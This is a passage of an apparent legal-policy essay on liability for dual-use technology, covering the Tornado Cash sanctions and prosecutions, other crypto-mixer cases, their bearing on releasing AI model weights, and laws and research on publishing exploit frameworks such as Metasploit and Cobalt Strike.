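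Criminal law has no such gap, because a general federal statute punishes anyone who aids a federal crime. Roman Storm, a developer of the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash, has tried to rely on *Cox* in a criminal case. *Just Security*'s *Artificial Guilt?* compares two prosecutions to show when aid usually becomes criminal. Managers of Backpage, a classified-advertising site, edited prostitution advertisements to disguise them and coached the advertisers, and several went to prison or pleaded guilty. FedEx kept shipping drugs for online pharmacies after official warnings, but prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. Some crimes require only recklessness (consciously ignoring a serious risk). *Artificial Guilt?* rates the chance of liability for such crimes as low for AI developers at present, but higher for a developer who ignores repeated, credible warnings of a specific and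 imminent harm.

Negligence does not require intent either. Mexico sued the gun makers mainly for negligence, and it had to argue aiding and abetting only because a 2005 federal law shields gun makers from most suits over criminal misuse. No equivalent federal law protects those who release AI models.

Courts abroad can also give more weight to what a supplier knew or failed to do. In 2005 an Australian court held the makers of Kazaa, a file-sharing program much like Grokster's, liable for authorising infringement, partly because they had not used available filters. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a video platform can itself infringe copyright if it knows of a specific illegal upload and does not promptly remove it. A site that hosts a model's weights could meet such a duty, but the releaser could not remove copies already on other people's computers.

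## Tornado Cash: publishing code and running a service

Roman Storm, who has tried to use *Cox* in a criminal case, is one of three developers behind Tornado Cash, a program for making private payments on the Ethereum blockchain. They published code that nobody can now change or withdraw. They also ran a website for it and earned money as it grew. An American appeals court, a New York jury and a Dutch court have each considered how much the developers controlled, and gave it very different weight.

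### How a payment went through the mixer

A blockchain is a public record of transactions kept by many independent computers. On the Ethereum blockchain, anyone can see how much ether, its currency, each address sends and receives. The record does not name the owners, but once somebody connects an address to a person, everyone can see that person's payment history. Judge Willett (2024), in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, describes people with good reasons to avoid this. One wanted to donate to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers, and another had learned that someone had linked his cryptocurrency to his physical address.

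Tornado Cash hid the link between the address that paid money in and the address that took it out. Smart contracts, which are programs stored on the blockchain, held pools of ether in fixed amounts, such as 1, 10 or 100. A user moving 100 ether went through four steps:

1. The user's device picked two random numbers, *n* and *s*, which together made up a secret note. It then calculated *C* = *H*(*n*, *s*), where *H* is a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse.
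2. The user sent 100 ether and *C* to the pool, which added *C* to a public list.
3. Later, the device sent the pool a new address and a zero-knowledge proof, which showed that it knew the numbers behind some value on the list without revealing which value. It also sent *H*(*n*).
4. The pool checked the proof, made sure that nobody had used the same *H*(*n*) before, and paid 100 ether to the new address.

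Nobody approved deposits to a Tornado Cash pool or withdrawals from it. An observer could see both but could not tell which deposit matched which withdrawal. If five people had each deposited 100 ether, a guess at which deposit matched a given withdrawal had a one in five chance of being right. With only one depositor, the pool hid nothing. A thief therefore depended on other people's deposits, including honest people's, for cover.

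A new address contains no ether, so it cannot pay the fee that Ethereum charges for each transaction. Sending it ether from the old address would reveal the link between the two. Independent operators called relayers therefore submitted the withdrawal and paid the network fee, in return for a charge. In Willett's example, the network fee is 1 ether and the relayer charges 2, so the user receives 97 of the 100 withdrawn. The pool sent the user's share directly to the new address, and relayers never held it.

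The system was non-custodial, meaning its makers never held or controlled users' money. Only someone with the note could withdraw a deposit. Most people used the mixer through a website that created the note and prepared the transactions, but a skilled user could send instructions directly to the pool.

### What the developers could still change

Storm, Roman Semenov and Alexey Pertsev launched Tornado Cash in 2019 and could at first update its pools. In May 2020 they held a public ceremony in which more than 1,100 people contributed random data to the proof system, so that no one could forge a withdrawal unless every contributor colluded. The developers then gave up their control over the pools, which became immutable smart contracts, programs that nobody can alter or switch off.

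They did not give up control of everything else:

| Part | What it did | Who could change it after the ceremony |
|---|---|---|
| Pools | Held deposits and checked withdrawals | Nobody |
| Website | Created notes and prepared transactions | The developers, and later also token holders by vote |
| Relayers | Submitted withdrawals for a fee | Each relayer's operator |
| Relayer registry, added in 2022 | Listed relayers and collected a charge from them | Token holders by vote |

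The developers created the TORN token after the ceremony and set aside 30% for themselves and early backers. Owners could vote on parts of the project if they locked up their tokens, though most never did. From 2022, a relayer needed TORN to join the registry. For most withdrawals through a relayer, the registry collected a charge and paid it to owners who had locked up their tokens. Heavier use of the mixer could therefore make TORN more valuable, even though the pools charged nothing.

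Two attacks showed how much the difference mattered. In May 2023, someone used a disguised proposal to take over the voting system. Blockworks' *Hijacker's Remorse in Tornado Cash Governance Tussle* reports that the attacker could drain the tokens locked there but could not touch users' deposits, because the pools were immutable. In early 2024, someone used another proposal to slip malicious code into copies of the website. According to Protos' *Tornado Cash funds 'at risk' after hacker injects malicious code*, the code sent users' notes to the attacker's server. Anyone with a note can withdraw the money, so control of the website was enough to put these deposits at risk, even though the pools worked exactly as before.

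### The sanctions

North Korean hackers known as the Lazarus Group were among the mixer's heaviest users. They stole $455 million in 2022 and sent it through the mixer, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). The analytics firm Elliptic traced about $1.5 billion of the mixer's funds to crime. Willkie repeats the US Treasury's figure of more than $7 billion laundered, but that was roughly all the money that had ever passed through the mixer.

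On 8 August 2022 the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list. The listing covered the website and 37 smart contracts, at least 20 of them immutable. The sanctions barred Americans from using the mixer, and GitHub suspended the project's repositories. OFAC later explained that Americans could still read and discuss the code, and that people with money in the pools could apply for a licence to withdraw it. In November 2022 OFAC replaced the listing with one that described Tornado Cash as an organisation run by its token holders.

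An Ethereum user cannot refuse a payment, so anyone could send a stranger money from a sanctioned program. Soon after the listing, somebody did this to several well-known people, including the television host Jimmy Fallon.

Six users sued, with funding from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. OFAC had relied mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the President block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. A trial judge in Texas ruled for the Treasury in 2023. On 26 November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reversed that decision.

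Writing for the court, Willett reasoned that property is something a person can own, and that owning it requires at least some control, such as the power to keep others out. Nobody can keep anyone out of an immutable pool. Even after the listing, "the targeted North Korean wrongdoers are not actually blocked from retrieving their assets".

The Treasury replied that its regulations define property to include contracts and services "of any nature". Willett answered that everything on the regulation's list, from mortgages to merchandise, is something people can own. He also held that the pools are neither contracts nor services, because a smart contract involves no agreement between two parties and a tool used to provide a service is not itself the service. Finally, the Treasury argued that Tornado Cash profited from the pools as an inventor profits from a patent. Willett found that the fees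 came from the relayer registry, which token holders could change, and that the Treasury had not shown that any foreigner had locked up tokens to receive the fees.

The ruling covers only the immutable contracts, not code in general. It leaves open whether OFAC could list the registry or the website, and whether Tornado Cash is an organisation that OFAC can sanction at all. An awkward consequence of the reasoning is that software remains open to sanctions if its developer keeps an off switch, but may be protected if the developer destroys it. Willett acknowledged that the government's concerns were legitimate and suggested that Congress might update the statute, which dates from the 1970s.

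The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the list on 21 March 2025 and argued that this made the case moot. The Texas judge nevertheless entered final judgment against the Treasury the next month and barred it from enforcing the old listing. The pools had never stopped running. In *A Hacker Who Stole $270 Million Is Moving It Into Tornado Cash*, Barrington (November 2026) reported that a thief had begun sending tens of millions of dollars through them.

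### The charges against Storm

Federal prosecutors in New York charged Storm and Semenov in August 2023. Authorities arrested Storm in Washington state, but Semenov was abroad. The indictment alleged three conspiracies: to launder money, to violate the sanctions on the Lazarus Group, and to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business. A conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime, so prosecutors did not have to show that Storm had moved any stolen money himself.

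*Van Loon* did not resolve the sanctions charge, because that charge concerned helping the Lazarus Group, which had been under sanctions since 2019, and did not depend on whether OFAC could list the mixer. Fifth Circuit decisions also do not bind a judge in New York.

The third offence is broader than its name suggests. Section 1960 of the federal criminal code applies to money transmitting businesses that lack a state licence or have not registered with the Treasury, and also to those that move funds the defendant knows came from crime. Prosecutors dropped the registration theory two months before the trial and kept the one about criminal funds.

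In September 2024, Judge Katherine Polk Failla denied Storm's motion to dismiss the case. She held that a business can transmit money under section 1960 without controlling the money, so the non-custodial design offered much less legal protection. She also rejected a First Amendment defence because the charges concerned what the software did rather than any ideas in the code.

### The trial

The trial began in July 2025 and lasted about three weeks. *U.S. v. Storm* (2026), by the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that supports Storm, summarises both sides. Prosecutors told the jury that the mixer had handled more than $1 billion in criminal proceeds, that the founders had made over $12 million, and that they had continued to run and promote it after learning that thieves were using it. A lawyer for BitMart, an exchange that hackers had robbed in 2021, testified that he had asked Tornado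 Cash for help and was told that its developers could do nothing.

The developers could not alter the pools, but prosecutors argued that they could have required identity checks on the website or designed the relayer registry to block stolen money. In April 2022 the developers added a filter that blocked sanctioned addresses from the website. Prosecutors called it a token measure because a thief could move the money to a new address first.

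The defence argued that Storm had published privacy software and had made no agreement with any criminal. It said that users kept control of their money throughout, and that the pools would have accepted the hackers' deposits whatever he did to the website. It also denied that he had profited from the criminals' transactions.

The defence was probably right that better screening on the website would not have stopped the Lazarus Group, whose members could reach the pools in other ways. But a defendant violates section 1960 by taking part in a business that moves money he knows is criminal, whether or not he could have prevented the crime. The website, the registry and the tokens made it easier for prosecutors to describe Tornado Cash as a business, which would have been much harder if Storm had posted the contracts in 2019 and done nothing more. The prosecutors' list of missed opportunities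 was weaker evidence on the money laundering charge, because a developer can fail to install a filter out of principle, laziness or greed without having agreed to help launder money.

On 6 August 2025 the jury convicted Storm of the section 1960 conspiracy but could not agree on the money laundering and sanctions charges. Some reports, including Blockworks' *Roman Storm seeks acquittal in Tornado Cash trial*, wrongly say that the jury acquitted him on sanctions. This matters because the Constitution forbids a second trial after an acquittal but usually allows one after a deadlock.

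### The acquittal motion and *Cox*

Storm asked Failla on 30 September 2025 to acquit him on all three charges. A judge deciding such a motion must view the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution and can acquit only if no reasonable jury could convict. Storm's lawyers argued that failing to prevent a crime is different from agreeing to assist it. Prosecutors replied in November that they had proved he built and controlled the mixer, as cryptonewz (2025) reported.

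The Supreme Court decided *Cox* in March 2026, while the motion was pending, and the defence quickly told Failla about it. Storm's lawyers closely compared a developer who knows that thieves use his software to Cox, which was not liable merely for knowing about its subscribers' piracy. Prosecutors replied on 7 April, in a letter quoted by Inner City Press (2026), that *Cox* was "inapposite" because Storm's conduct "bears no resemblance" to Cox's.

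The prosecutors have the better argument on the section 1960 conviction. *Cox* interpreted judge-made rules on civil liability for copyright infringement, whereas Congress wrote section 1960 and made knowledge of the money's criminal source enough for the part of the offence at issue. *Cox* is more useful to Storm on the deadlocked charges, since it supports his point that serving a wrongdoer does not prove a shared purpose. Even there it is only persuasive authority, not binding, and prosecutors can also distinguish the facts because Cox sold ordinary internet access, while Tornado Cash existed to hide where money came from.

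Failla heard argument in April 2026 but did not rule. Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* reports that a prosecutor caused a stir in the courtroom by implying that people whose money had mixed with criminal funds might also be liable. Taken literally, that means someone who used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine could be liable, as well as a hacker. Amanda Tuminelli, the head of the DeFi Education Fund, complained that the government still misunderstood the technology, including how a user interface works.

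Prosecutors had already asked to retry Storm on the two deadlocked charges, which together carry up to 40 years in prison. Failla first set the retrial for October 2026, to go ahead only if her ruling on the motion left any charges to try. On 25 August, with the motion still undecided, she moved the date to 26 April 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026).

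If the judge acquits Storm on the deadlocked charges, prosecutors cannot appeal or retry him on them. If she overturns his conviction, which carries up to five years in prison, prosecutors can appeal, because a higher court could restore the jury's verdict without a new trial.

Storm has pointed out that Chainalysis, a firm that helped the government trace the stolen money, earned fees as a Tornado Cash relayer in 2022. The Block confirms this from court documents. This makes it harder to treat taking fees from the mixer as in itself a sign of criminal purpose, though it does not give Storm a legal defence.

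### Pertsev's conviction in the Netherlands

Dutch police arrested Pertsev two days after the American sanctions in 2022. In May 2024 a court in 's-Hertogenbosch convicted him of laundering about $1.2 billion and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison.

Pertsev argued, as Storm later did, that the pools ran by themselves and that he could not stop criminals from using them. The Dutch judges accepted that the pools were automatic but held their makers responsible for designing them that way. In their view, Tornado Cash combined strong concealment with almost nothing that would let anyone identify users or trace stolen funds, and the developers kept building it as reports of thefts increased. The judges therefore did not consider it an innocent tool that criminals had happened to misuse. Dutch law treats a person who knowingly accepts a considerable chance of a result as intending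 it. That standard is lower than requiring proof that the developers wanted the laundering to happen, and much lower than the intent *Cox* requires in copyright cases.

The developers' decision to make the pools unchangeable therefore helped Tornado Cash in Texas and hurt Pertsev in the Netherlands. The two rulings do not strictly conflict, because a developer can be responsible for creating pools that he can no longer stop. The Fifth Circuit asked whether anyone owned the pools in 2022, while the Dutch court asked who was to blame for creating them.

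The Dutch court's reasoning would be hard to limit to mixers, because cash and encrypted messengers also hide people's dealings and lack any means of investigating their users. The court relied on facts specific to Tornado Cash, especially the scale of the thefts and the developers' knowledge of them, but gave little guidance on how many safeguards would have been enough.

Pertsev appealed, and in February 2025 a court released him with an electronic tag to prepare his case. In August 2025, Willkie noted that the appeal was reportedly still in progress. The conviction does not bind American courts, and under Dutch law it is not final until the appeals are over.

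### Samourai Wallet and Bitcoin Fog

The founders of Samourai Wallet, Keonne Rodriguez and William Lonergan Hill, had a weaker claim than Tornado Cash's developers to have merely published code. Samourai was an open-source Bitcoin wallet, and users held their own keys. Its mixing feature, Whirlpool, combined payments of equal size from several users into one transaction, so that an observer could not tell whose coins went where. Whirlpool needed a central server to arrange these transactions, and the founders ran that server and charged for the service. Whirlpool stopped working when the authorities seized the server in April 2024, whereas the Tornado Cash pools had kept running through two years of sanctions.

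Prosecutors also had damaging statements from Rodriguez and Hill about purpose. In a private message, Rodriguez had described mixing as money laundering for bitcoin, and Hill had recommended Whirlpool on a forum for users of illegal online markets. But in 2023, officials at the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that regulates money transmitters, had told prosecutors that Samourai probably did not need to register, because it never had custody of users' coins. The defence learned of this only in 2025.

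The two men pleaded guilty that July to conspiring to run a money transmitting business that moved criminal funds, and prosecutors dropped the money laundering charge. In November Rodriguez was sentenced to five years in prison, the maximum, and Hill to four. The case shows what prosecutors were willing to charge, but it settles little about the law because the men pleaded guilty and no appeals court considered whether a non-custodial wallet can be a money transmitting business.

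Bitcoin Fog was an older, custodial kind of mixer. Users sent it their bitcoin and trusted it to send back different coins, minus a commission. In March 2024, a jury in Washington convicted Roman Sterlingov of money laundering and running an unlicensed money transmitting business, and he was sentenced to twelve and a half years in prison. His main defence was that he had used the service but never operated it. The conviction survived his appeal in September 2026. The case offers little guidance on published code, because whoever ran Bitcoin Fog took possession of other people's money.

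In 2019, before any of these prosecutions, FinCEN issued guidance saying that someone who supplies anonymising software is not a money transmitter, but someone who uses the software to provide an anonymising service is. Bitcoin Fog was clearly a service. Samourai supplied software and ran a server that the mixing depended on. Tornado Cash is the hardest of the three to classify because the part that moved the money needed no operator, but the parts that made it convenient to use did.

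### Promises from Washington

In April 2025 Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, told prosecutors to stop pursuing mixers for what their users did, or for regulatory violations that the operators did not know about. Storm's trial went ahead on the theory that he did know. On 21 August, two weeks after the verdict, Matthew Galeotti, the acting head of the Justice Department's criminal division, said that writing code without ill intent is not a crime. *After Roman Storm Trial Motion for Acquittal Still DragonFly SDNY Unsealing Pends* (Lee, 2025) places his statement in the history of the case.

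Galeotti also said the department would approve no new charges under the part of section 1960 used against Storm if the software was truly decentralised, only automated payments between users, and gave no third party custody and control of their assets. Tornado Cash arguably met the custody condition, though prosecutors would say that the website and registry made it more than automated software. The promise covered only new charges, and because it is a policy, a defendant cannot enforce it in court and a later official can withdraw it. In March 2026 the department's New York office asked to try Storm again for money laundering and sanctions violations, which the promise did not cover.

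Legislation would be more dependable. The House of Representatives passed the CLARITY Act, a broad bill on cryptocurrency markets, by 294 votes to 134 in July 2025, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *tornado cash developer roman storm fights for acquittal in court*. Under the House text, a blockchain developer who does not control users' money would not be a money transmitter, but a House vote alone does not change the law. In February 2026 members of both parties introduced a separate bill that would limit section 1960 to businesses that control their customers' assets.

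Both proposals adopted the idea that FinCEN had used in 2019 and Failla had declined to read into section 1960. They covered only money transmission, so a developer could still face charges of money laundering or sanctions violations. The DeFi Education Fund told Failla that upholding Storm's conviction would give the government "unlimited power to prosecute any software developer" whose code others misuse. That is an overstatement, because prosecutors would still have to prove that the developer ran a business and knew about the misuse. But a maintainer who runs a popular website for a free program, accepts donations and reads news of its misuse might reasonably wonder how different their own situation is.

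### Publishing weights and running a model

Section 1960 and the laundering statutes concern money, and no equivalent American offence covers running an AI model for people known to be criminals. The mixer cases are therefore an analogy for AI. Its most useful part is the difference between the pools and everything around them.

Someone who only publishes model weights has even less connection to later misuse than the makers of Tornado Cash's pools had. Tornado Cash's users shared the same pools, and each deposit helped hide the others. Someone who uses a downloaded model to write fraudulent emails runs a separate copy and gets no help from anyone else's use. The Dutch court's reasoning is the main threat to such a releaser, because it treats the choice to publish something uncontrollable as part of the wrong. A prosecutor using this reasoning would point to missing safeguards and to warnings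 the releaser received before publication. The releaser could answer that a general-purpose model, unlike a mixer, does not exist to conceal anything.

Many developers that publish model weights also run a service. Moonshot, for example, sells hosted access to Kimi. If it learned that a hosted user was committing fraud and left the account open, a prosecutor could show that it knew of a particular crime, kept helping and was paid for that help, which is close to the case against Storm. Publishing the weights would not excuse its conduct as a host, and it should not be responsible for every downloaded copy just because it runs a service. However, a jury that hears about both activities might not judge them separately.

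Fees can connect a developer to the use of its model even when another company hosts it. A court filing made public in 2025 showed that Meta shared revenue with companies that hosted its Llama models, which resembles the relayer registry's charge. Taking a share of the revenue would make it harder for Meta to say that its involvement ended when it published the weights, though it does not prove that Meta wanted any particular use. An official chat website or app would have a similar effect, because the developer could filter requests there and a court could ask why it had not.

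*Van Loon* would give a developer who releases model weights less protection from sanctions than it might seem to. The company that trained a model may still hold copyright in the weights or enforce a licence, and the Fifth Circuit accepted that copyrights are property. OFAC could also sanction the company itself and cut Americans off from its hosted model. As with the pools, people who already had the weights could still run them.

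## Exploit frameworks and laws against tools for crime

Prosecutors could use section 1960 against Roman Storm only because Tornado Cash moved stolen money. Many countries also have offences aimed at tools for computer crime, and a programmer can commit such an offence before anyone uses the tool. Security testers need much of the same software as criminals, so a carelessly worded offence exposes both to prosecution.

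### Metasploit and Cobalt Strike

A company can hire penetration testers to check whether intruders could get into its network. The testers attack its systems with permission and report the weaknesses they find.

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in other software, and an exploit framework is a toolkit that packages many exploits for testing. The American programmer HD Moore released the best-known framework, Metasploit, in 2003. Automatic scanners may warn a company about thousands of possible flaws. With Metasploit, a tester can check which of them an intruder could actually use, and whether an attack sets off the company's alarms. The security firm Rapid7 bought the project in 2009 and sells a paid edition, but the framework is still free and open-source.

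Cobalt Strike is a commercial product that Raphael Mudge launched in 2012 and the American company Fortra now owns. It imitates an intruder who is already inside a network, so that defenders can practise finding one. Such tools also save money. *SoK*, a survey by Zilberman, Puzis and colleagues of open-source programs that simulate attacks, includes automated audits, smaller testing teams and standard tests for new security products among the reasons for using them.

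Criminals like these tools because they work, come with instructions and are maintained by others. Another attraction is that investigators who find one on a network cannot immediately tell whether it belongs to a criminal or a tester. Fortra vets its customers, but intruders also steal licences for commercial tools or crack trial versions, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Obtain Capabilities* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods. In 2020 the security company Recorded Future found more than 10,000 servers controlling malicious software. Cobalt Strike accounted for 13.5% of them and Metasploit for 10.5%, though some of those servers may have belonged to testers.

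### The argument over publishing

People were arguing about such software before either product existed. In April 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, for free. It checked a network for well-known weaknesses and explained how to fix them. It did not break into anything, but anyone could scan someone else's network with it as easily as their own. Farmer lost his job at Silicon Graphics shortly before the release, and newspapers compared publishing SATAN to handing out weapons.

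Nobody traced a wave of break-ins to SATAN. In late 1996 Farmer surveyed about 1,700 prominent websites, including those of banks and newspapers, and found serious weaknesses in nearly two-thirds of them, about twice the rate in a random sample. Administrators soon treated scanners as routine tools. This history only modestly supports publishing exploit frameworks, because a framework can exploit the kinds of weaknesses that SATAN only reported.

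By late 2019 security researchers were arguing, mostly on Twitter and in blog posts, about whether to keep publishing "offensive security tools". Many of the critics defended networks for a living. Their best argument was that a free, well-tested tool saves an attacker the time and money of writing his own, and helps him avoid mistakes that would let defenders catch him. Most critics wanted authors to show restraint, for example by sharing a tool only with vetted professionals or by releasing it together with a way to detect it.

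Supporters of publication replied that defenders cannot prepare for attacks they have never seen. Criminals trade tools among themselves whether or not researchers publish them, so secrecy would mainly affect students, small companies and anyone else who cannot afford commercial products. Publication can also push a manufacturer to fix a flaw it has ignored.

The history of Mimikatz supports both sides. Benjamin Delpy, a French programmer, released it in 2011 to show that Windows kept users' passwords in memory in a recoverable form. He had told Microsoft, which did not consider this a real vulnerability because an attacker would already need control of the computer. Two years later Microsoft gave customers a way to turn the feature off. By then intruders had adopted Mimikatz, and in 2017 Russian military hackers built its method into NotPetya, malware that did billions of dollars of damage.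 Delpy's program probably made Windows safer, but many organisations had not turned the feature off by the time attackers arrived.

The argument resumed in March 2021, when GitHub removed a researcher's exploit code for Microsoft's email server. By then, some governments had been prosecuting people over hacking tools for more than a decade.

### Article 6 of the Budapest Convention

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a Council of Europe treaty from 2001, has about 80 member countries. Article 6 requires them to pass laws that criminalise making, selling or distributing a program designed or adapted "primarily" for breaking into, intercepting or damaging computer systems or data. This requirement covers only people who intend the program to be used for such a crime.

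The drafters considered covering only programs made exclusively for crime, but thought prosecutors would hardly ever be able to prove that. Covering every program a criminal could use would have included ordinary administrators' tools. They compromised on programs made "primarily" for crime, which should exclude most dual-use software, according to the treaty's explanatory report. Article 6 also exempts authorised testing. Governments can opt out of most of the article, and the United States partly did so.

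The intent condition protects a tester even if the tool's design fails the first condition. A researcher who writes malware to test whether an antivirus program catches it designs it as a criminal would, but does not intend anyone to commit a crime with it.

### Germany's section 202c

Germany's version, section 202c of the Criminal Code, took effect in August 2007. It punishes anyone who prepares certain computer crimes by making, obtaining or distributing programs "whose purpose" is to commit them. The legislature left out the word "primarily" and the treaty's separate intent condition. Because a program has no purpose of its own, researchers could not tell whether the author's, the supplier's or the user's purpose mattered.

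Several German projects moved abroad or took down their tools. The magazine *TecChannel* tested the law by filing a criminal complaint against the government's information security agency, which had pointed visitors to a password-cracking program. Prosecutors declined to act.

The director of a security company, a university lecturer who gave students such tools, and an ordinary computer user then complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. On 18 May 2009 three of its judges refused to hear the complaints, because none of the three faced a real risk of prosecution. In explaining why, the judges said the statute covers a program only if someone wrote or modified it intending it to be used for crime, and only if that intention shows outwardly, for instance in the program's design or in how its maker sells it. A program is not covered merely because it is suitable for crime, or even especially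 suitable. People who obtain real malware to test defences also commit no offence, because they are not preparing a crime.

The ruling largely restored the protections that the legislature had left out. Its formal authority is limited because the court declined to hear the case, but German lawyers generally follow its interpretation.

### Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act

The British offence depends much less on the tool. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, in force in England and Wales since October 2008, covers an "article", which includes any program or electronic data. A person commits an offence by making or supplying one intending it to be used for computer crime, or by supplying one "believing that it is likely" to be used that way. The maximum sentence is two years.

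Belief is a low standard for a popular dual-use tool, because its maintainer will usually expect some misuse. Section 3A contains no exception for tools with substantial lawful uses, and it is unclear whether "likely" refers to each copy or to all copies together.

Parliament left this problem to prosecutors. Guidance from the Crown Prosecution Service tells them to consider whether a program was developed solely for crime, whether legitimate businesses sell it, and how many people use it lawfully. To decide whether a supplier thought criminal use was likely, they should look at what the program does and how carefully the supplier considered who would get it. Supplying it only to a closed list of vetted professionals counts more in the supplier's favour than posting it openly.

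Most of these factors would favor Metasploit, but its open posting would count against it. In practice, prosecutors have chosen clearer cases. In 2018 Goncalo Esteves received a two-year sentence after pleading guilty to supplying software that hid malware from antivirus programs, and to running a website where customers could check that it worked. But the guidance does not bind courts, and prosecutors can rewrite it, so the maintainer of a free tool depends heavily on prosecutors' restraint.

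### The conviction of Taylor Huddleston

The United States has no general offence of making hacking tools. Federal law bans some narrower categories, such as devices for secret eavesdropping, but otherwise prosecutors have to connect a tool's author to other people's crimes. They did this with Taylor Huddleston, an Arkansas programmer who wrote NanoCore, a program for controlling another computer remotely.

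Huddleston sold NanoCore for about $25 and said he meant it as a cheap alternative to the products schools and IT departments use to manage their machines. He told customers not to use it for hacking, and sometimes disabled the copies of those he caught doing so. But NanoCore could also steal passwords and secretly switch on a webcam, and he advertised it on Hack Forums, a site where many members openly discussed breaking into computers. Buyers used NanoCore to attack more than 100,000 machines.

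He also ran Net Seal, a licensing service that let software sellers check that a customer had paid. One of his clients, a student named Zachary Shames, used it to sell software that secretly recorded what people typed. About 3,000 people bought the software and infected some 16,000 computers with it.

Huddleston pleaded guilty in July 2017 to aiding and abetting computer intrusions, and a federal judge in Virginia sentenced him to 33 months in prison the following February. He admitted that he knew some customers had malicious plans and that he intended his products to help them carry out those plans. Because he pleaded guilty, no jury weighed the evidence of his intent against his warnings to customers, and the plea set no precedent.

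Just Security identifies three facts that help show whether a supplier meant to assist crime: how specific the help was, whether it mainly benefited criminals, and how far the supplier built the business around them. Huddleston's help to Shames was specific, since he knew what Shames was selling and kept processing the licences. His choice of forum was evidence of which buyers he wanted. The case over NanoCore alone would have been harder, because he could point to lawful uses and had punished some abusers. His ability to disable copies supported his claim that he acted responsibly, but it also gave him a continuing connection to his buyers, which the author of an ordinary download lacks.

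### The control on intrusion software

Governments also tried to control exports of hacking tools. Around 2012, researchers found that European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents and journalists. In December 2013, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control exports of systems for creating, operating or delivering "intrusion software", which evades a computer's defences to extract data or run outside instructions. The controls also covered technology for developing intrusion software.

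The members did not list the intrusion software itself, so that victims could send malware samples abroad. Published software was also exempt, including the free version of Metasploit. But the definition described how the software worked without mentioning permission or harm, and testing products work in much the same way as spyware.

The European Union applied the control from the end of 2014. In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed its own version, which would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. The proposal drew more than 260 comments, most of them critical. A researcher who finds a flaw in a foreign company's product usually has to explain how to exploit it, and that explanation could count as controlled technology. The rule could also cover a conversation between two colleagues of different nationalities in the same American office. Google said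 it might need tens of thousands of licences. That September, Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because of uncertainty over Japan's version of the rule.

The Commerce Department shelved the proposal, and American officials went back to the other Wassenaar members to renegotiate. In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack. They also replaced "operation" with the narrower "command and control", which excluded many ordinary products from the controls.

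The American rule finally appeared in October 2021 and took effect the following March. An exception lets companies export these tools to most countries without a licence, unless they know or have reason to know that the customer will break into systems without permission. Many exports to countries such as China and Russia still need a licence.

The researchers' objections improved the rule but do not show that the original idea was wrong. The worst spyware companies were a few commercial sellers, and licensing can restrain a seller who has to name the customer. Much depended on the officials who issued the licences. Italy gave the spyware maker Hacking Team a broad export licence in 2015 and withdrew it only in 2016, after a leak revealed the company's customers.

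### What researchers have measured

Litvak (2020), a researcher at the Israeli company Intezer, wrote in *VB2020* that both sides of the dispute over publishing had made their claims with "very little evidence". He compiled dozens of open-source attack libraries (code that programmers build into larger programs) and recorded patterns in the compiled code. He then searched for those patterns in Intezer's malware database. A match could show that a group had reused a library even if no public report had mentioned it. The study covered 129 open-source tools and groups ranging from petty criminals to state-backed teams, according to Information Security Buzz (2020).

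Litvak found attackers at every level using open-source tools, and concluded that more and more groups were getting their capabilities this way. Libraries that were easy to add to other programs were common, while tools that took expertise to use were much rarer. This suggests that convenience matters to attackers, and that the critics are right that published tools reduce the effort an attack takes.

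The mapping cannot show how many attacks would have happened without the tools. A gang that used a free library might otherwise have bought one, written its own or given up. The sample may also exaggerate how much groups rely on published code, because copied code is easier to recognise. Reuse also helps defenders, since Litvak used the patterns to write detection rules.

In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Bilge and Dumitraș examined data from 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before public disclosure, for an average of 312 days. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose between twofold and 100,000-fold. But disclosing a flaw is different from releasing a working exploit, and a public warning also leads security companies to look for attacks they had previously missed.

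*Improving Vulnerability Remediation Through Better Exploit Prediction* (Jacobs et al., 2020) examined about 76,000 flaws published between 2009 and 2018. Of these, 12.8% had public exploit code, and attackers used 5.5%. Only about half of the flaws that attackers used had public exploit code, so attackers often manage without it. Even so, flaws with public code were far more likely to be attacked than flaws without it.

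In 2021 the Cyentia Institute and Kenna Security examined 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. They estimated that attackers gained a head start of more than six weeks when exploit code came out before a fix. This comparison is the most useful one for a researcher deciding when to publish, but neither this study nor the larger one is an experiment. Researchers tend to write exploits for the widely used products that criminals also target, and they sometimes publish because attacks have already begun. Both patterns would produce a link between publication and attacks even if publication had no effect.

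The campaign against unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike tested whether an owner can take a tool back from criminals. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) announced it as a joint effort with Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group through which hospitals and health companies share warnings. The three organisations obtained an American court order that let them notify internet providers, which then helped take the criminals' servers offline, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*. In a separate operation in July 2024, police and companies reported 690 internet addresses to providers in 27 countries, and the providers took down 593.

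Fortra's 2025 *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* reported that after two years the number of unauthorised copies "observed in the wild" had dropped by 80% and the partners had seized more than 200 web domains. The average time between finding a copy and removing it had fallen to less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide.

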